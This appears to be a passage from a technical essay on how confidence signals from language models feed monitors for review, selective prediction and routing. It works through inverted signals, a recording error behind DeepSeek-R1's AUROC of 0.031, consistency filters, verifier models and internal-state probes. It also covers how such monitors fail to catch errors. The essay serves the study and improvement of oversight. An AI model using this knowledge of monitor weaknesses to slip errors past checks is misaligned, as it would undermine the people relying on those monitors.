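An inverted confidence signal causes harm when a monitor relies on it. A monitor is any rule or system that uses a confidence signal to decide which outputs to accept, check, escalate or block. The simplest monitor accepts every answer whose confidence is above a threshold and withholds the rest. This is called selective prediction, and the share of answers accepted is called coverage. Other monitors pass low-confidence answers to a person, or send the question to a stronger and more expensive model. Developers without graded answers also use confidence to estimate a model's accuracy. All of these uses depend on errors being concentrated among low-confidence answers.

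### What an inverted signal costs

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a team has time to review any 200 answers. The reviewers fix every error they see, and the other 800 answers go out unchecked.

| How the team picks answers to review | Errors found | Errors left in the 800 | Error rate of the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Lowest confidence, working signal | 100 | 100 | 12.5% |
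| Lowest confidence, inverted signal | 20 | 180 | 22.5% |

With the inverted signal, the team finds half as many errors as it would by picking answers to review at random. Even a weak inversion can do this. If we treat all reviewed answers as tied with each other, and do the same for accepted answers, the inverted signal's AUROC is 0.44, slightly below the chance level of 0.5. The working signal's is 0.69.

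The reviewers would probably not notice that 22.5% of the higher-confidence answers are wrong. They find errors in only 10% of the lowest-confidence answers, and might reasonably conclude that the rest are even more accurate.

Selective prediction has a similar problem. Developers raise the confidence threshold to reduce errors, but with an inverted signal this tends to increase the error rate. For example, accepting every answer might give an error rate of 20%, while accepting only the 100 most confident answers gives 35%.

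For routing, the cost also depends on the stronger model. Suppose it corrects 60% of the errors it receives and spoils 5% of the right answers. Routing 200 questions then gains 55 right answers with the working signal, 16 with random choice and 3 with the inverted signal. If it spoils 10% of the right answers, the inverted signal leads to a net loss of 6. (Even a working signal can't help if the stronger model is no better at the hard questions, which is what sank Ding's cascade.)

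A monitor can still help when its signal's AUROC is below 0.5. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers, the 70 least confident and the 130 most confident are wrong, and the 800 in between are right. The AUROC is 70/200, or 0.35. Reviewing the 200 least confident answers still finds 70 errors, compared with an expected 40 from random review. But a developer who accepted only the 100 most confident answers would accept only errors. The most important test of a monitor is therefore at the threshold it will use.

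### An AUROC of 0.031

The most extreme inversion on record, from a study of selective prediction, turned out to be a recording error. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and then whether to bet that it was right. Answers kept with a bet ranked highest in confidence, followed by those kept without a bet, withdrawn with a bet, and withdrawn without one.

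The items came from six tasks, which *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) describes in detail. Five had fixed answer options and covered learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive function. The sixth required free-text answers and let the model choose beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit.

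The signal was weak but useful for most models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.717, and its accuracy rose from 92.7% on all items to 98.7% on the most confident 30%. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had an AUROC of 0.031. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% on all items to 55.1% on the most confident 30% and 11.3% on the most confident 10%.

If R1 had been unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, its AUROC would have been near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.031 means that the signal separated them almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the signal would have given 0.969, far better than any other model in the study. Either R1 read or used the two questions in an unexpected way, or the software recorded its choices wrongly.

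*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), the first paper in the series, took the first view. R1 both withdrew its answer and bet on it for 37.1% of the items it got right, and the paper attributed this to the model's training to reason at length. But the results by task already suggested otherwise. R1 made no errors in four of the six tasks. Its AUROC was 0.504 on metacognition and exactly 0.000 on the free-text task, where it declined 71 of 72 items.

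In November 2026, Cacioli corrected *Screen Before You Interpret* in a new version. When R1 declined to answer a free-text item, the software had recorded "keep" and "bet" by default, and the grader had marked the missing answer as wrong. Each refusal therefore counted as an error made with the highest possible confidence.

This accounts for the whole figure. Of R1's 77 recorded errors, 71 were declined items and six were real. Only six of the 446 right answers in the other tasks were also kept and bet on, so right answers scored an average of 0.007 against a declined item. Against the six real errors they scored 0.319. The weighted average is

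$$\frac{71 \times 0.007 + 6 \times 0.319}{77} \approx 0.031$$

Without the declined items, R1's accuracy stays near 98% at every level of coverage. The value, 0.319, is still below 0.5, mostly because R1 bet on five of its six errors but on only 39% of its correct answers. With only six errors, however, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.50.

R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, which remains odd. A monitor that accepted only the answers R1 kept would accept 24 out of 452, all of them right. Such a monitor would be nearly useless, but it wouldn't favour errors. Withdrawal may not have signalled doubt, since R1 often bet on answers it had just withdrawn. Another recording fault is also possible, because Cacioli had no record of the model's raw text for these five tasks. When R1 gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 on MMLU questions, it had an AUROC of 0.769.

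The study also reported large differences between tasks. The next table gives three models' AUROCs on the five tasks with fixed answers. The brackets show the number of errors, calculated from the accuracy figures.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.671 (13) | 0.649 (13) | 0.540 (7) |
| Metacognition | 0.673 (7) | 0.747 (14) | 0.744 (8) |
| Social cognition | 0.945 (6) | 0.804 (9) | 0.814 (5) |
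| Attention | 0.741 (4) | 0.466 (1) | 0.763 (3) |
| Executive function | 0.965 (2) | 0.626 (10) | 0.577 (5) |

Haiku's apparent inversion on attention rests on a single error, and Sonnet's 0.965 rests on two. Sonnet's 0.485 on the free-text task looks no more reliable, because about half of the errors the grader recorded there, 83 of 168 across all models, were correct answers in a different notation. The spread in scores is a good reason to check each task separately, but we can't use it to identify the tasks on which these models' confidence fails.

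### A screening test

Cacioli's series also proposes a test to run before relying on a signal. It borrows from personality questionnaires, where psychologists first check whether a person has answered "true" to everything. If a model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, that suggests blanket confidence, and if it withdraws at least half of its right answers, that suggests blanket withdrawal. The signal is inverted if the model withdraws a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

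In the corrected version, a model's keep-or-withdraw signal passes only if the model withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Fifteen of the 20 models passed, R1 failed for blanket withdrawal, and the other four were indeterminate. None of the 20 models had a significantly inverted signal.

Separating these failures is useful because a model that keeps every answer may need a different question, while an inverted signal needs to be reversed or dropped. But the test has little power on accurate models. It needs at least 35 errors to establish blanket confidence if the model kept all of them, and 139 if it kept 95%. Ten of the 20 models made fewer than 35. When Cacioli reran the test on random halves of the items, only six models got the same result at least 90% of the time.

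The April study presented the test as a proven predictor of selective prediction. Cacioli now calls the comparison behind that claim close to circular, because both sides of it used the same answers and largely the same decisions. The test's rules also changed after the results were known, so it still needs a trial on new data.

### Models that are consistent and wrong

Declined items distorted one study's results, but a monitor can also fail on real errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports the financial test that Bahuguna cited. The paper examines evaluation without labels, where developers treat an answer as reliable if the model repeats it. Despite the title, the models tested answered exam questions and did not judge other models' work.

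GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions from four financial datasets. For each question, another model wrote three variants of a given type, for example by shuffling the options, rewording the question, translating it or adding irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues scored consistency from 0 to 1 and set the usual threshold at 0.8.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
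| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency is not inverted here. As a two-level signal, it has an AUROC of 0.66, and accepting only consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third. But 60% of the errors are among the accepted answers.

A stricter threshold hardly helps. Consistent errors make up 5.24% of all items at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.05% at a threshold of 1. (The paper also reports that only 77.7% of the consistent errors had identical responses throughout. That is hard to square with the 5.05%, because a consistency of 1 is supposed to mean identical responses.)

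The filter accepts 89.7% of the items, which is close to the 91.3% the models got right only because 1,213 accepted errors roughly offset 1,577 rejected right answers. Someone without labels could easily take the accepted share as a good estimate of accuracy, but the two kinds of mistake may not offset each other on another test.

The signal was probably weakest on FinQA, where models calculate answers from financial tables. There, 271 of 327 errors (83%) were consistent. If the filter accepted about 93% of right answers on FinQA, as it did overall, the AUROC would be only 0.55. Zhang and colleagues recommend grading a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field, and reporting the error rate of the accepted answers.

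### Finding the sign

We cannot tell whether a signal is inverted without marked answers. Suppose a model gives half of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and we know that 200 are wrong but not which ones. Here are two possibilities.

| | Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.6 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 50 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.66 |
| World B | 150 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.34 |

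Unlabelled data alone can't show whether confidence rises or falls with correctness, because the questions, answers, confidence values and overall accuracy can be the same in both cases. More unlabelled answers would only give a more precise estimate of the distribution of confidence. Agreement with a second signal doesn't settle the question either, because a popular misconception can raise both signals on a wrong answer. We could infer the direction from unlabelled data only by assuming that some other signal tracks correctness, and we would need labelled answers to check that assumption.

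So someone has to grade a sample of answers, which should include some that the monitor would accept. In the review example with the inverted signal, grading 200 low-confidence answers and 200 others would find about 20 errors in the first group and 45 in the second. That difference is more than three standard errors. With 50 answers in each group, it would be less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

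Mild inversions take more errors to detect. Cacioli simulated a model that kept 85% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.45. The screening test detected the inversion in 40% of runs with 40 errors and 92% of runs with 150. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, collecting 150 errors from a random sample means grading about 3,000 answers.

The marked answers used to check a signal's sign must come from the same model, prompt and task that the monitor will be used on. When twenty models stated their confidence on two separate samples of MMLU questions, their AUROCs on the two samples correlated at 0.88. But the models whose stated confidence best tracked correctness on MMLU were not the ones whose keep-or-withdraw choices best tracked it (rank correlation −0.07). The three Gemma 3 models passed the keep-or-withdraw test, yet their stated confidence had AUROCs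 of only 0.50 to 0.57. A sign check therefore seems to carry over to new questions of the same kind, but not to a new way of asking for confidence.

### Reversing the signal

If a check finds that a signal is inverted, reversing the signal helps only as long as the inversion lasts.

The sign of the correlation can change with the dataset. The eight models in *Answer or Defer?* had correlations of opposite sign on two sets of brain scans. A new model version can also change a signal a great deal. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the AUROC of stated confidence on MMLU rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for its successor, Gemma 4 31B. Confidence ratings can change even when the version doesn't. When Cacioli retested GLM-5 three months later, 98.5% of its answers were graded the same, but the correlation between its two sets of confidence ratings was only 0.71.

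R1 shows the risk of relying on a faulty check. Anyone who trusted the original AUROC of 0.031 would have reversed the signal and preferred answers that R1 had withdrawn without a bet. On the five tasks with fixed answers, 256 of those 257 answers were right. All 24 answers that R1 kept were also right, so reversing the signal would not have corrected any errors.

Reversing the signal makes sense when graded answers keep coming in and the inversion is large and well understood, such as a known preference for "yes" on a fixed mix of questions. Otherwise, dropping the signal seems safer. In the example above, reviewing answers at random finds 40 errors, twice as many as relying on the inverted signal, and doesn't require knowing which direction the signal points.

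### Separate rules for each domain

If a signal works in some subjects and fails in others, a monitor could use it only where it works. The best data on this comes from Cacioli's atlas, which covers 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions in six subject groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied and professional questions (95% interval 0.794 to 0.960) and 0.485 on natural science (0.470 to 0.497). The AUROC over all subjects was 0.712, which doesn't show this difference. A monitor for this model should probably ignore stated confidence on natural science questions.

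For most models, the subject profiles are too noisy to use. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the typical correlation between a model's profiles in the two halves was only 0.16. The median combination of model and subject had 20 errors. Gemini's gap is also the widest of 33, and picking the widest gap tends to exaggerate it.

The average over all models was much steadier. Applied and professional questions had the highest mean AUROC (0.750), and natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655) had the lowest. These results support extra caution in the weaker subjects, but they give no reason to reverse the signal in any of the three, because all three averages are well above 0.5.

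The first version of the atlas also had a recording problem. It gave GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, an AUROC of 0.530, but the software had found no confidence rating for 980 of the 1,500 answers and recorded 50 instead. On the other 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.800.

Even when higher uncertainty goes with more errors, thresholds need a separate check for each domain. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) set thresholds for 19 uncertainty methods so that each would catch a chosen share of errors, then measured how far the share caught on new questions was from that target. With P(True) on Llama-3-8B, the average gap on TriviaQA was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold came from other TriviaQA questions and 25.5 points when it came from grade-school mathematics. Semantic entropy was less affected, with gaps of 3.5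 and 7.3 points. A monitor meant to catch 80% of errors might therefore catch 55%, or send far too many answers to review.

### Combining signals

Bakman and colleagues also found that combining several scores detects errors better than single methods, and that a simple average can work well. The scores are wrong in partly different cases, so averaging cancels some of the noise.

An inverted signal spoils a plain average. To see by how much, suppose a signal's values follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, with means $d$ standard deviations apart. Then, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

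$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

For the average of two such signals, put on the same scale and with a correlation of $\rho$ among answers that are all right or all wrong, the gap is

$$d = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a gap of 0.74, and 0.40 to a gap of −0.36. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, their average has a gap of 0.27 and an AUROC of 0.58, which is 0.12 lower than the good signal alone. Reversing the inverted signal before averaging would raise the AUROC to 0.71, barely better than the good signal alone.

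Answers labeled as correct or incorrect make it possible to combine signals better, since a model fitted to them can give an inverted signal a negative weight. Like reversing the signal by hand, this works only while the signal stays inverted. When the inversion is mild, leaving the signal out barely reduces the monitor's accuracy.

Averaging the signals also can't recover information that none of them contains. Token probability, stated confidence and agreement all come from the same model, and a strongly learned misconception can make all three high.

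### A second model

Evidence from outside the model doesn't necessarily share its mistakes. It can come from looking up cited sources, running generated code, or consulting a second model. Tan and colleagues built a detector that uses a second model to catch self-consistent errors.

They started with a probe on the model's internal state at the last token of the answer, and trained it on marked answers to predict whether an answer was wrong. Then they gave the same question and answer to a second model, called the verifier, and trained another probe on its internal state. With $s_M$ and $s_V$ for the two error scores, the combined score is

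$$(1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

and they chose $\lambda$ on held-out marked answers. Adding the verifier improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10. For Mistral-12B on SciQ, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.363, a probe trained on the same dataset scored 0.773 alone and 0.855 with the verifier. Probes trained on the other dataset scored less, 0.69 to 0.79 alone and 0.79 to 0.88 with the verifier.

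The next table compares verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The probe on Qwen's own internal state had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small Llama is weaker than the model it checks but still adds useful information, perhaps because it makes different mistakes. When the verifier is one of the two large models, it gets nearly all the weight. These models probably know many of the answers, so a developer who can run one might do better to have it answer the questions.

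How well this works depends on how many errors the models share. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, but the overlap was much larger in the financial test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they shared, 3.5 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues expected if the models erred independently. If the shared items are typical, each model was consistently wrong on roughly 225 of them, so about 70% of each model's consistent errors on these items were shared.

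Some overlap in errors is natural, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and two models can both be wrong without giving the same wrong answer. Still, even if errors were independent among older open-weight models on trivia, they may not be among frontier models on professional exams. Before relying on a second model, a developer should count how many of the first model's confident errors the second one catches.

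### Reading the model's internal state

Probes on a single model take less compute, but their value depends on what they learned to predict. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to tell these problems from clean ones. The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions. But the same probes had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

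The paper treats this as a gap between what a model has encoded and what it does. The result is a fair warning against using an error detector to predict failure, but it is weak evidence that internal states can't predict failure. Every problem in the second comparison contained a planted error, so a probe trained to detect planted errors should score them all about equally high, which alone would give an AUROC near 0.5. The four models without long reasoning also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors cut this by 4 to 8 points, so few cases counted as failures. A fairer test would train a probe on the failures themselves.

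Tan's probes were trained on correctness, and they stayed well above 0.5 even on self-consistent errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for internal signals. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and was later shown each answer again and asked whether it was correct. A probe on the model's state just after the original answer predicted this verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of stated confidence, token probability and the answer's actual correctness reached 0.908. Among wrong answers that the model went on to change, the probe also partly predicted which changes would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.614, while the other signals did no better than chance.

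However, the verdict can be wrong. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the verdict would flag 80 of the 1,000 answers in the review example, 64 of them wrong and 16 right. The model would have confirmed the other 136 wrong answers, so even a probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would miss them.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

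If a model's ratings track something other than correctness, training might make them track correctness. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were not in the training data. Training raised the average correlation between the models' stated estimates and the probabilities they actually gave from 0.04 to 0.73.

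What the models had learned depended on how close the test questions were to the training questions. To show this, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with the consistency of the answers. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_j$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

A model that gives one option a probability of 0.91 and three others 0.03 each has a consistency of 0.71, whether or not the most probable option is right. Its accuracy on that question is 0.91 if that option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong.

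Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. On new medical topics, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although its true accuracy was often lower. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine.

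The trained signal was not inverted on the medical questions, and a correlation of 0.81 is very good. But outside its training topics it seems to become another measure of agreement, so it should fail where agreement fails. A test with many self-consistent errors could invert it, even though it performed very well during training.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief exactly as firmly as a true one, in which case examining its internal states would not reveal the error. Tan and colleagues' probes are evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since even those trained on another dataset could partly separate self-consistent errors from right answers. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and Yax and colleagues made their predictions before the model had written an answer. Some confident errors do seem detectable from a model's internal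 states, but developers need answers marked right or wrong on topics close to those the monitor will face.
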